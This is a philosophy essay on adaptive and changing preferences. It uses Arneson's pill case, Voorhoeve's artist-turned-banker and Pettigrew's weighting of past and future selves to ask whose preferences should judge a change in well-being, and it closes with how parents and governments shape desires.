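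It is often good advice to adjust one's desires to what one can get. Rawls expects citizens to adjust their tastes to the income they can reasonably count on, and he thinks it would be unfair to make people with modest tastes pay for other people's lack of foresight. Someone who learns to enjoy cheaper wine has lost very little. The advice is much less welcome when the hard-to-satisfy desire is for the company of a particular person, or for finishing a difficult piece of work.

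### Bare persons and the pill

Rawls used the term "bare person" for someone who would follow this advice wherever it led, ready to drop any aim or loyalty if new ones would bring more satisfaction. He describes a society that shows how strange such a person would be. One group loves contemplating nature and values gentleness, while the other enjoys risk, rivalry and self-discipline, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. A bare person in the gentle group would still join the adventurers as soon as she learned they were more satisfied. Rawls thought this made psychological sense only on a hedonist account of the good, on which she is comparing amounts of agreeable feeling.

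Rawls was contrasting two ideas of a just society, and he added that his remarks did not show utilitarianism to be false. Arneson used the bare person to test a theory about what is good for an individual. He imagined a pill that replaces a person's loves with easily satisfied desires.

Suppose someone offers this pill to Marta, who loves her daughter and is writing a history of her town. The daughter is often ill and the history is going badly. If Marta takes the pill, she will stop caring about both and will want just as strongly to count the blades of grass on her lawn, Rawls's example of a pointless aim in *A Theory of Justice*. The pill is safe, and she will never be bored or regret taking it.

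Most people would refuse the pill and would be horrified if a friend took it. But on the desire-satisfaction view, it would make Marta better off, so she ought to take it if she is asking only what is best for herself. Her new desire would be as strong as the old ones, so she can't object that it would matter less to her. Her daughter would lose a mother's love, but that is a moral objection about the daughter's good. The pill would also frustrate Marta's desire to keep her present loves. On this view, though, that single desire, which the pill would also remove, is outweighed by decades of getting what she most wants nearly every day.

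Worthless desires were already a familiar problem. The American philosopher Chris Heathwood notes that many writers consider defective desires a decisive objection to theories that count people's actual desires. Robert Adams, for example, called them "the gravest disadvantage of the theory". The usual complaint is that satisfying a pointless desire does a person no good. The pill makes the problem worse, because the desire-satisfaction view implies that a person without such desires can have a good reason to acquire them.

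### Giving more weight to autonomous desires

A natural repair is to say that satisfying a desire does a person more good if she formed it autonomously. Marta's love for her daughter developed over years of looking after her, whereas the pill would bypass her judgment. The invented numbers below illustrate the repair, taking the value of having a desire to be its strength (out of 10) multiplied by how far it is satisfied and by how autonomous it is (each from 0 to 1).

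| Desire | Strength | Satisfaction | Autonomy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's present love | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| An easy desire that somebody implants in her | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| The same easy desire, which she chooses for herself | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Without the autonomy factor, the easy desire would be worth 9 to Marta however she came by it. With the factor, it is worth only 1.8 if someone slips the pill into her tea. Her present love is worth 4, so the pill makes her worse off. This seems right. But if she reads the leaflet, thinks about it for a month, and freely decides to take the pill, the desire is worth 9, more than twice as much as her present love. The weighting therefore still gives her a strong reason to take the pill herself.

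Arneson calls someone who would do this an autonomous bare person. She might satisfy every condition in the accounts of autonomy we have considered, since she knowingly arranges the change herself, as the hypnotist's client does in Christman's example. Marta might even set a review trigger, such as reconsidering if the lawn dies. Her choice disturbs us because she gives up her daughter for a lawn, and it would disturb us just as much if she had thought it through very carefully.

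Even under this weighting, a pill that someone else gives Marta may come to count as good for her. In the illustration, the implanted desire becomes worth more than her present love once its degree of autonomy exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44. As we saw with Mele's Beth, people can gradually make implanted values their own. If Marta spent ten years reflecting on her love of the lawn and became able to give it up, but kept it, the person who drugged her tea could say that the pill had turned out to be good for her.

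Refusing to count any desire that a person acquires in order to be more satisfied would rule out too much. A keen runner who loses the use of her legs might deliberately learn to love singing, because she knows she will be miserable if running is all she cares about. She has the same motive as Marta, and her method might be just as artificial, yet the change seems very good for her because singing, unlike what Marta came to desire, is worth loving.

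### Why Arneson gave up informed preferences

Another repair is the informed-preference view in Arneson's early essays. In "Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare" (1989), Arneson counted only the self-interested preferences that a person would have if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. He defended the same idea in "Liberalism, Distributive Subjectivism, and Equal Opportunity for Welfare" (1990).

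On this early view, how a person came to her values could affect how much they counted. If someone gives up Buddhism for Hinduism after deliberating better than before, satisfying her new values counts for more than satisfying the old ones, so she need not be worse off even if her new aims are harder to achieve. This seems better than a theory that always favours easily satisfied tastes.

But Arneson also had to account for people whose desires resist improvement. He imagined having a taste for cheap thrills that ideal deliberation would remove but that was in fact firmly fixed in his character. His first-best preferences are those he would have if such deliberation could correct his desires without difficulty. His second-best preferences allow for the fact that his desires are hard to change. He concluded that a friend choosing a birthday present purely for his benefit should probably give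 him a bottle of jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley's poems, although his first-best preference would be for the poems.

This advice is sensible for presents, but it doesn't help much with the pill. Once the pill has fixed Marta's love of the lawn, her second-best preference is to count grass. Her first-best preference would differ only if clear thinking could show her that loving the lawn is a mistake. But she need not be wrong about any fact about the grass. She wants to count it for its own sake, and a basic desire like that is hard to correct with information.

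Arneson faced a more realistic version of this problem. According to *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), he at first hoped that ideal deliberation would restore the ambitions of people who wanted little because they had been oppressed. He then recognised that the damage might be irreversible. A person who has suffered what he called a "horrible preference-affecting injustice" might learn all the facts, think clearly, and still wholeheartedly want very little. On the informed-preference view, she has a good life if she gets what she wants.

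The same article describes two other problems that moved him. First, someone can have every right to run her own life and still be wrong about what makes it go well. Second, people want many things that have no bearing on their own welfare. After seeing a famine appeal on television, a man may strongly want distant strangers to have food, but he isn't better off if they get it. We could let the man decide which of his desires concern his own welfare, but he would then need an idea of welfare that doesn't depend on desire satisfaction.

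In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) rejected every version of the desire-satisfaction view. He came to prefer the objective list view, which holds that some things make a life go better whatever the person's attitude to them. In a survey of his own work, Arneson says he committed himself to such a list in a 2016 essay. His examples of what belongs on it are enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, and relationships of love and friendship.

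This was partly a return to his early views. In his doctoral dissertation, he had criticised Rawls for not centring his theory of justice on an objective account of well-being, though he never published that criticism. "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality", which he wrote in 1992 but did not publish until 2004, denies that a person must have a positive attitude towards something for it to benefit her.

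### What is wrong with the pill

Arneson explains our unease about the pill by saying that we already believe some aims are objectively better than others. We can test this with the reverse case, in which a man loves only counting grass and is very good at it. A pill would turn him into a botanist with several close friends and difficult questions about mosses to answer. He would be frustrated much more often, so on the desire-satisfaction view he should refuse it. Yet most people would think the pill was good for him, even though it replaces his desires in exactly the same way that Marta's pill replaces hers.

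The objective list view can easily explain why. Marta would gain enjoyment but lose her relationship with her daughter, the achievement of finishing her book, and much of her interest in the history of her town. The grass counter would lose some enjoyment but gain friendship, knowledge and a chance of achieving something. Arneson accepted in 1999 that satisfying a person's important aims could itself be on the list. But it would be one good among several, and Marta could not make up for losing the others just by having aims that were easy to satisfy.

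On this view, the origin of a desire doesn't directly determine how good it is to satisfy it. If Mele's Beth writes an excellent book after the dean has her brainwashed, the book is an achievement and so makes her life better in one respect. This can be true even if the dean wronged her, her devotion to philosophy wasn't her own when she wrote the book, and she lost more than she gained. Similarly, the choir singers' daughter can benefit from her love of choral music even if her parents gave it to her before she could judge it.

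The origin of a desire can still matter in less direct ways. A desire that someone implanted for his own purposes is less likely to be for something worthwhile than one that a person formed by trying things and noticing which she found rewarding. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives a fairly standard list of goods that includes autonomy alongside pleasure, important knowledge, friendship and significant achievement. If autonomy belongs on that list, Beth's life is worse in one respect because someone else chose her values. But large enough gains in other goods could outweigh that loss, so the doubtful origin of a desire would not make satisfying it worthless.

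On this approach, Ines's contentment is good for her, and so are her relationships with her family and any skill she takes pride in at home. But if she had a gift for electrical work and would have enjoyed using it with colleagues she liked, she has missed something good, even though she no longer wants it.

### Proportionate and effective love of the good

Arneson contrasts proportionate and effective love of the good. A person loves the good proportionately if she loves each good in proportion to its value, which seems a natural standard if some things are more worth wanting than others. On this standard, a great novel should move her more than a competent one, and her friend's life should matter to her more than her stamp collection. She loves the good effectively if her desires lead her to a life that contains as much of it as possible.

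These standards often conflict. A zoologist may be convinced that nothing in the world is as fascinating as a certain family of beetles. Her enthusiasm is out of proportion to their importance, but without it she might never have spent twenty years working out how they evolved. She has more knowledge and achievement in her life because she loves one small part of the good too much.

Arneson makes a similar point with a variant of the fable of the fox and the grapes. The grapes are still sweet, so a fox that desired things in proportion to how good they are would keep longing for them. But longing for grapes it can't reach does the fox no good. Suppose it stops caring about grapes and comes to love blackberries, which are nearly as nourishing and within reach. The fox is then better off, even if it never noticed its desires changing. If it instead comes to want only to lie under the vine and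 sneer at grapes, it can easily satisfy that desire but gains very little from doing so. Both foxes adapted in the same way, but the first does better because it now wants something good that it can have.

Arneson's other example is the love between Heathcliff and Catherine in Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*. Catherine compares her love for Heathcliff to the eternal rocks, but she marries another man and dies young. Heathcliff spends most of the rest of his life on revenge and makes the next generation suffer. Nobody is so wonderful that nothing else should matter, so their love is out of proportion.

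The lack of proportion can't be the whole problem, though. Most parents love their own child far more than other children who are just as clever and charming, and this seems to be good for the parents as well as the child. Heathcliff's love is bad for him mainly because it can't bring him a life with Catherine and it prevents him from finding friendship, worthwhile work or peace of mind elsewhere. If Catherine had married him and they had been kind to each other, an equally disproportionate love might have been the best thing in both their lives.

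This suggests that effectiveness is the better guide to which desires a person should try to form. But it seems to bring back a kind of bare person. If Marta should have whatever loves would bring the most objective good into her life, she should apparently be ready to trade her daughter and her history for a more rewarding family and a better book.

Unlike the desire-satisfaction view, the objective list view limits such exchanges. Someone who would drop a friend whenever a better one came along hasn't really got a friend, so always being ready to exchange would deprive her of friendship, one of the main goods on the list. Achievements also tend to require sticking with a project when others look more promising. But this doesn't rule out every exchange. A mediocre composer with a great talent for chemistry might have a better life if a pill made her love chemistry. Some people will find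 that disturbing too, but I suspect far fewer would pity her than would pity Marta.

### Must a person care about what is good for her?

A hybrid account says that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she has some positive attitude towards it. Arneson notes that Derek Parfit seems to accept a view like this. Parfit held that pleasure in worthless things has no value, and neither do knowledge and love without any pleasure. On this view, the good for someone is to engage in worthwhile activities and strongly want to. Richard Kraut similarly held that a person must love something worth caring about and be related to it in the right way.

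Hybrid accounts handle the pill case easily, because Marta would care about the lawn but the lawn isn't worth caring about. They also preserve an attractive feature of the desire-satisfaction view, that nobody's life can go well merely because it contains things she doesn't care about.

Arneson denies that a person must care about something for it to make her life better. In an example from the 1999 essay, Samantha has written an excellent poem but thinks it is worthless, because she has unreflectively accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem still makes her life better. In a second version, she also loves someone who loves her in return, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy on which attachments make a life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of contentment from other things. On a hybrid account, the relationship contributes nothing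 to her well-being, which Arneson finds very hard to believe.

The poem is a convincing example, but the relationship is a slightly odd one. Loving someone normally involves wanting to be with him, so it isn't clear that a woman who doesn't want the relationship at all can have what makes love good. A defender of a hybrid account could say that Samantha does care about her lover, regardless of her philosophy, and that this is why the relationship benefits her.

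Arneson agrees that Samantha would be better off if she valued her poem, because well-founded satisfaction in one's work is itself a good. He thinks people often confuse this with the stronger claim that nothing can be good for us unless we value it. It is usually harder to get much out of something we don't value, but that is a fact about human psychology and doesn't support the stronger claim. Both he and the defender of a hybrid account would therefore encourage Samantha to take her poem seriously. On a hybrid account, though, the poem would become good for her only once she took pride in it, while Arneson thinks it already benefits her and her pride would add to that benefit.

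In 1999 Arneson found it plausible that a life could not be satisfactory overall without a certain amount of subjective satisfaction, however well it went in other ways. More recently, he has said he is inclined towards a list with no such thresholds. A life full of love, knowledge and achievement but with no enjoyment could then in principle be a good one. Many people who agree with him about the poem will not want to accept this.

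*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a compromise: an item on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after careful reflection. Samantha's poem probably benefits her on this view, since she would be unlikely to keep her theory of art if she thought about it carefully. But the compromise makes a person's good depend on the standards she would use in reflecting, and other people may have shaped those too. A woman brought up to despise learning might reject it calmly and consistently. If that counts as a rational rejection, her upbringing is the reason learning is not good for her. If it doesn't count, because there are good reasons to value learning whatever her family taught her, then whether learning benefits her seems to depend mostly on its objective value.

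### The subjectivist's reply

A defender of the desire-satisfaction view can reply that the argument about the pill misrepresents the view. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) distinguishes two versions of it. On the first, what is good for a person is the combination of having a desire and having it satisfied. On the second, which Van Weelden prefers, what is good for her is the thing she desires, and her desire explains why it is good for her. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the second version, meeting Shatner is what is good for her, and she may not care at all about the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him.

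This is an improvement, because Marta wants her daughter to be well and doesn't care about having many satisfied desires. The pill would give her nothing that she now values. But Van Weelden grants that the two versions may have identical implications for how well off any given person is. On both, Marta would still be better off after taking the pill. To avoid that result, the subjectivist has to give her present desires priority over those she would have later, which requires a separate argument.

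A simpler reply is that it can be reasonable to refuse something that would make one better off. Arneson said in 1989, when he still held the informed-preference view, that practical reason doesn't require anyone to pursue her own welfare as far as possible. People sacrifice their welfare for things they care about more, and his example was someone who devotes herself to saving the whales. Marta might admit that the pill would be better for her, and refuse it because she cares more about her daughter than about her own welfare. This explains her refusal without assuming that it is objectively better to love a daughter than a lawn.

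I think this is the subjectivist's best reply, but it doesn't work for people who have no loves to give up. In the 1999 essay, Arneson remarks that when we wish a friend's new baby a good life, we mean a life that is good for the child. Suppose the parents could choose what their newborn will want when she grows up. They could give her the usual desires for friends, interesting work and someone to love, which life would often frustrate, or they could give her an equally strong desire to count grass. The baby doesn't love anyone yet, so neither choice would make her betray anything. On the desire-satisfaction view, the parents should give her the desire to count grass, for her sake. Hardly anyone would do this, mainly because they would want her to have a good life.

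The subjectivist could accept this conclusion and try to explain why it seems so wrong. Perhaps, when we picture a woman counting grass, we can't help imagining how bored and lonely we would be in her place. If she found grass as absorbing as a mathematician finds numbers, we might pity her only because of our own preferences. The subjectivist can also fairly point out that an objective list needs a justification. Arneson admits that there are big questions about how to choose the items without being arbitrary and how to weigh them against each other.

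We can stipulate that the woman never feels bored or lonely and still not want that life for a child, so boredom and loneliness can't be the whole explanation. Our reluctance doesn't seem to be merely a matter of our own tastes either. A father who loves football and is bored by music can be delighted that his daughter grows up loving the cello, but he would be dismayed if she grew up loving only the lawn. He can tell a life he wouldn't enjoy from one that has little in it to enjoy, even if he couldn't list everything that makes a life good.

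## When preferences change, which ones should judge the change?

Marta would refuse the pill because she judges it by the loves she has now, but it isn't obvious that these should take priority over the ones she would have afterwards. People's values also change through work, marriage, illness or age, and people often judge such a change differently by their new values than by their old ones.

### Wanting a life and wanting the values that go with it

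Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, distinguishes limited from extended preferences. A person's limited preferences rank situations, assuming her current tastes and values stay the same. Her extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and the preferences she would have in it. An artist may have a limited preference for painting in poverty over working in a bank. He could safely choose by that preference if careers never changed people's values. But if business school would make him love banking, he has to compare being a poor artist who loves art with being a rich banker who loves finance, and only his extended preferences cover that comparison.

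Two food lovers who enjoy the same dishes have the same limited preferences about dinner, but their extended preferences differ if one would gladly trade her love of food for a love of music and the other would not. Two hedonists, who care only about pleasure, have the same extended preferences even if one gets her pleasure from concerts and the other from meals.

A change in limited preferences alone causes no difficulty. Suppose a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at her favourite fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. She has wanted the most enjoyable dinner all along, so she should have the steak, and we don't have to choose between her old taste and her new one. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) has a stranger example. One pill would make you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another would make you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate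 ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by the sorbet, or the second followed by the ice cream. Either way you will end up preferring the ice cream, but you should obviously choose the first menu, because you will love what you get.

Perhaps a deeper preference stays constant beneath every change of preference. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a view of this kind. On their view, someone who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure throughout, and only her body has changed. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) replies that it is hard to find anything similarly constant when a person who prefers a life without children adopts a child and comes to prefer being a parent.

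Voorhoeve adds that people care which preferences they have, and not only because some are easier to satisfy. Someone committed to a friend, a cause or an art wants to keep caring about it. A loving husband tries to keep his love alive, whereas Rawls's bare person would do so only if no other love promised more satisfaction. Voorhoeve concludes that anyone who measures welfare by preferences should count extended preferences.

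### Paul's two verdicts

Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who might become a successful banker. Voorhoeve represents Paul's extended preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. The combination of life and values Paul thinks best, being a successful artist with an artist's values, gets 1, and the one he thinks worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's values, gets 0. Paul rates his present life, with his present values, at 0.8, which means he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. He rates being a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would rate it at 1.

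If someone had brainwashed Paul into loving finance, we could discount his later opinion, as we might with Mele's Beth. But Voorhoeve sets aside changes caused by coercion, oppression, unduly narrow options or interference with a person's reasoning. Paul's values change because of the friends he makes, or simply as time passes, and he doesn't mind changing this way, either as an artist or as a banker.

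One method is to judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. His rating then rises from 0.8 to 1, so the change is a gain. The advantage of this method is that the result always matches how Paul thinks his life is going at the time. But it ignores what he now thinks about becoming a banker. It even implies that a grant to keep him painting would do him less good than a place at business school, because he could satisfy a banker's values more easily.

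The other method is to judge both lives by Paul's present preferences. The change is then a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3, as Paul would say today. But suppose he becomes a banker, and someone offers him a way to turn back into a struggling artist. If we still judged by his original preferences, we would have to say that accepting would make him much better off, overruling his view as a banker that his life could hardly be better.

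A natural compromise is to average the two sets of preferences, weighting each by how long he holds it. Suppose Paul has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. Voorhoeve points out that evening classes that revived his taste for art would then count as good for him, even if he saw no value in them. On the earlier figures, staying in the bank scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. Returning to the artist's life and values scores at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if the banker rates that life at zero. He would need to be a banker for at least fifteen years before staying scored as high as returning.

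The average can also favour a change that the artist now thinks would be much for the worse. If Paul had painted for only ten years and could expect thirty in the bank, the banker's life would score 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, slightly more than the 0.8 he gives to remaining an artist.

### Filling the basket twice

Voorhoeve was arguing against the informed-preference standard that Arneson defended in 1989 and 1990 and later gave up. The standard was meant for a society whose members disagree about how to live. They need a public measure of welfare that lets each person recognise what she wants for herself and does not rank one reasonable idea of the good life above another. Measuring each person's life by her own fully considered preferences seems to meet both requirements. Arneson described the good, on this view, as "an empty basket that is filled for each individual" by her own evaluations.

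Paul would fill the basket with different things at different times. More information would not help, because Voorhoeve assumes that both sets of preferences would survive ideal deliberation with all the relevant facts. Whichever set we use, we will at some point disregard what Paul wants for himself.

Voorhoeve therefore suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values can all recognise as important. Some items are broad, such as developing one's capacities, success in one's main endeavours, and the life one wants with family and friends. Others are more specific, such as health, leisure and wealth. The list also includes whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. It is a public standard for questions of justice and, unlike the objective list view, doesn't imply that these things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them.

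The usual objection to such a list is that it gives everyone's goods the same weights, and so fails to respect each person's view of her own life. Voorhoeve answers that no preference-based measure can fully respect those views either, so the list may respect them as much as any measure can. He is right about preference-based measures, but this does not show that the two approaches fail equally often. On a preference-based measure, a monk whose considered values never change is exactly as well off as he thinks he is, while the list would always count his poverty against him. The list might also favour the banker over the artist because the banker has more money and success, even though it would give some weight to Paul's wish to remain an artist.

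A related project uses extended preferences to compare how well off different people are, but people's extended preferences differ. Voorhoeve's other character, Rob, has a banker's values and would hate to exchange them for an artist's. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that economists were wrong to think everyone must have the same extended preferences. He also argues that comparisons of well-being must have some other basis. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, find extended preferences less puzzling than others have supposed, but don't think they offer a promising defence of preference-satisfaction theories.

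### Governing oneself through a change

Whether the change is good for Paul is a separate question from whether he governs himself while it happens. Many accounts of autonomy require a person to endorse her preferences on reflection. Pettigrew points out that what she endorses depends partly on her preferences, so if those change, we need to know when she has to endorse them. If endorsing a preference while she has it is enough, a willing addict is autonomous. If she has to endorse it beforehand, many people who come to love being parents are not autonomous, because they did not endorse a parent's values until they had children.

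Christman's 1991 conditions face the second problem. Under them, Paul's love of banking is autonomous only if he would not have resisted its growth had he attended to it. As an artist he probably would have resisted, since he rates the result at 0.3. The banker's values then fail the test, although nobody deceived or pressured him. This seems to let a person's earlier self veto too many changes. A shy boy who despises parties might have resisted becoming sociable, but his later love of company can still be his own.

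Arneson's requirements suit Paul's case better. They require only that he remain ready to review his plan of life when he has reason to, so he may give it up even if he did not approve of doing so in advance. If Paul notices that he would rather read the financial pages than paint, asks himself why, and decides to apply to business school, he is still governing himself. But if he drifts into a job at a bank and realises years later that he no longer cares about art, he has lost some control over his life, though he can regain it by thinking seriously about whether to stay.

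Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her successive selves, where a self lasts as long as her values do. One could say that both can be autonomous, but their claims sometimes conflict. Suppose a woman wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once she logs on she will want to stay for half an hour, so she installs an app that will log her off after five minutes. If we consider her whole life, she is governing herself, but if we consider only the self who is online, someone else, her earlier self, has removed the option she wants most.

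Most people would side with the woman who installs the app, partly because her wish to stay online will soon pass and she will then be glad she logged off. The case is harder when the new values last. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he has become conservative and asks her to do so. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally someone who was made a promise can release the other person from it, so Parfit infers that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one she promised.

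One can agree about the promise without drawing that inference. The young man asked his wife to ignore exactly this request, so the request is a poor reason for breaking her word. Our sympathies may also depend on how the land would be used. If the young man had arranged to gamble the estate away, and his older self wanted to use it to feed his children, far fewer people would want her to refuse the older man's request.

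### Choosing on behalf of one's other selves

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* leaves these problems open, but Pettigrew's book proposes a rule for choosing when one's values may change. He compares a person to a company and her present self to its chief executive, who decides on behalf of her past and future selves as well. She should value each possible outcome by a weighted average:

value of an outcome = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

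Here U₁ is how much her first self values that outcome, a₁ is the weight she gives that self, and so on for her other selves. The weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure what will happen, she uses her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the rule to someone deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values remaining child-free at 12 and being a parent at 8, but if he adopts he will come to value being a parent at 128. If he gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38. Remaining child-free is worth 12, since he would keep his present values. He should therefore adopt, although he now prefers not to.

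With the same weights, Paul should remain an artist, because his present life is worth 0.8 to him and the bank is again worth 0.475. Leaving his past selves aside, he should become a banker only if he gives his future self more than 5/7 (about 0.71) of the weight.

However, this calculation assumes that the artist's and the banker's ratings are on the same scale. Voorhoeve assigns 1 to whatever a person with certain values thinks best, but this doesn't measure how strongly he wants it. Pettigrew rejects such comparisons. He imagines a man called Michael who keeps thinking of more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each becomes the new 0 on his scale and raises the rating of everything above it, so a lemon ice cream seems to become more valuable to him merely because he has imagined something worse.

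Suppose the banker is so placid that his rating of 1 equals only 0.6 on the artist's scale. Then no weights could favour the bank, because both selves rate it below 0.8. If he is so passionate that his 1 equals 2 on that scale, a weight of about 0.3 is enough. Pettigrew thinks people can put two selves on one scale by comparing differences. Paul might judge, for example, that his liking for some outcome would grow by as much as the difference in his liking for two outcomes he already knows. But he has never been a banker, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't accurately take up the point of view of a self they would become only through a transformative experience.

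Paul also has to choose the weights. Weighting all his selves equally would be simplest, but Pettigrew shows that this often makes it better to adapt to one's surroundings, however bad they are. Suppose a woman values her oppressive society at 4 and could reform it into one she would value at 5. She could instead learn to like it as it is, so that her future self would value it more highly. With one past, one present and one future self, weighted equally, she should give up on reform if that future self would value the unreformed society at more than 7. Equal weights could even imply that a slave should learn to be content. Pettigrew finds conclusions like these unpalatable and sometimes monstrous.

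He therefore lets people give no weight to selves whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to selves whose values are far from their present ones. He also thinks a person can owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. On this approach, Paul may give the banker little weight simply because the banker's values are far from Paul's present ones.

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives limited practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. She also doubts that people should always favour values close to their present ones. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, though he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit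 the money. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will later prefer to give to charity. If Fernanda favours her present values, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable for her to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

This addition is sensible, but it requires Fernanda to judge which of her values are better in order to choose her weights. In his early work, Arneson hoped to keep such judgments out of a public measure of welfare. The addition also helps Paul little, since neither art nor finance is clearly the morally better career.

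Pettigrew's rule does not settle whether Paul would be better off as a banker, because his weights may change along with his values. Suppose he becomes a banker and gives his new values three quarters of the weight and his old ones a quarter. Staying in the bank is then worth 0.825 to him, and he should return to art only if, as a banker, he would rate the artist's life above about 0.83. So, under the same rule, it can be right for Paul to keep painting while he is an artist and to stay in the bank if he becomes a banker.

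This is quite an attractive rule for governing oneself, because at each stage Paul listens to his other self but makes the decision himself. It is much less useful to anyone who wants to decide for him, whether a government or a machine built to satisfy preferences that it can also change. They would need to know his weights, and Pettigrew admits that these are hard to discover and that many people have never set them.

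## When may parents or governments shape what people want?

Pettigrew's rule starts from the values a person has now, and a newborn has none. Her parents begin to shape what she wants long before she can agree or object. Holding back wouldn't leave her preferences unshaped, because she would still pick them up from whoever happened to be around. Governments also influence preferences whatever they do, but they deal mostly with adults who already have wants of their own, and they can send people to prison.

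### What should parents aim at?

The American philosopher Connie Rosati begins "Preference-Formation and Personal Good" (2006) with the fact that people can't have everything they want. They have one life and limited means, and some pursuits are open only while they are young, so they have to choose among their desires and rank them. Rosati describes this as forming a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of aims. She thinks that people without one can neither live a recognisably good life nor function well as autonomous beings.

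On Rosati's account, parents have a good deal to do. If a girl wants above all to please everyone she meets, her aims won't be coherent, because different people want different things from her. If she drops each hobby when her friends do, her aims won't be stable enough for her to get far with any of them. And if her parents drill her in priorities she finds dreary, her aims will be ordered, but she won't want to live by them. To become autonomous, she needs some lasting attachments and enough confidence in her own reactions to rank those attachments herself.

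Feinberg was more concerned with what parents must leave alone. The right to an open future, which gave his 1980 essay its title, is one that a child can't yet exercise but others can violate in advance. For example, someone who cripples a baby before she can walk violates her right to walk later. Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. He held that education should send a child into adult life with "as many open opportunities as possible".

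Parents could close off nearly all of a daughter's options and raise her to be grateful for it. Feinberg argued that her gratitude does not settle whether they were right to do so, because the adult whose choices count is the one she would have become if her parents had kept her basic options open and had not forced her growth.

Arneson judges how parents shape a child's desires by her well-being over her whole life. If some things are objectively worth wanting, parents should encourage the desires likely to bring the most good into her life. An open future and a settled ranking of aims then matter mostly as means to that good, although autonomy may also be one of the goods.

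The three standards usually support the same choices, since a child who can read, make friends and stick at things does better by all of them. They support different choices for Nora, a four-year-old with a remarkable ear for music. Her parents could make her practise the violin for four hours a day, which would leave time for little else. They could let her try everything from chess to sailing and insist on nothing. Or they could have her choose three pursuits at seven, keep her to them for a year at a time, and ask her each summer which one to give up.

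Suppose the parents know how each upbringing would turn out. With the violin, Nora would become a fine, happy musician with close friends in her orchestra, but unfit for any other career. If she tried everything, she would have a dozen careers open at eighteen but spend her twenties unable to settle on one. With the yearly choices, she would have five careers open, pick one firmly, and live well, though not quite as well as she would as a musician. Arneson's standard favours the violin, and Feinberg's favours trying everything. Rosati's seems to favour the yearly choices, which would give Nora practice in ranking her own aims.

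Real parents don't know any of this, and their ignorance brings the standards closer together. If they might be wrong about Nora's talent, committing her to the violin is a large risk to her, so anyone who cares about her well-being has a reason to leave her a way out. Arneson himself argued against the Yoder decision in a 1996 essay with the political scientist Ian Shapiro. Trying everything also closes off some options. The philosopher Claudia Mills has argued that parents can't keep all of a child's options open, and a girl who first picks up a violin at fifteen has almost certainly lost the chance to be a soloist. Feinberg's right is therefore more convincing as a ban on upbringings that leave a child able to live only one kind of life than as advice to judge an upbringing by how many careers it leaves open.

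### Preferences that the law helped to make

Nora's parents can say that she had no settled preferences for them to overrule, but a government can't say this about its adult citizens. In "Preferences and Politics" (1991), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a government may still sometimes act against what its citizens currently want. He rejected the view that a government's only job is to satisfy existing preferences, which economists often measure by what people are willing to pay. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* calls this the subjective welfarist view, because it bases the authority for public action entirely on people's private preferences.

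Sunstein's main objection was that existing preferences are partly a product of existing law. People tend to value something more once they own it. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. The law decides who owns what in the first place. If it gives a factory the right to pollute a river, the villagers may offer little for clean water, but they might have demanded a great deal to give up clean water that was already theirs. Using their low offer to defend the law is circular, because the offer partly results from that law.

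Unjust conditions can have a similar effect. Ines's preference for housework is a poor reason to keep the ban that produced it. Sunstein thought a government could also act against private preferences in two other situations. Citizens may collectively want something they don't choose as consumers, as when people who mostly watch comedies vote to fund serious broadcasting. And a habit such as smoking may persist because continuing is easier each day than stopping, although stopping would be better over a lifetime.

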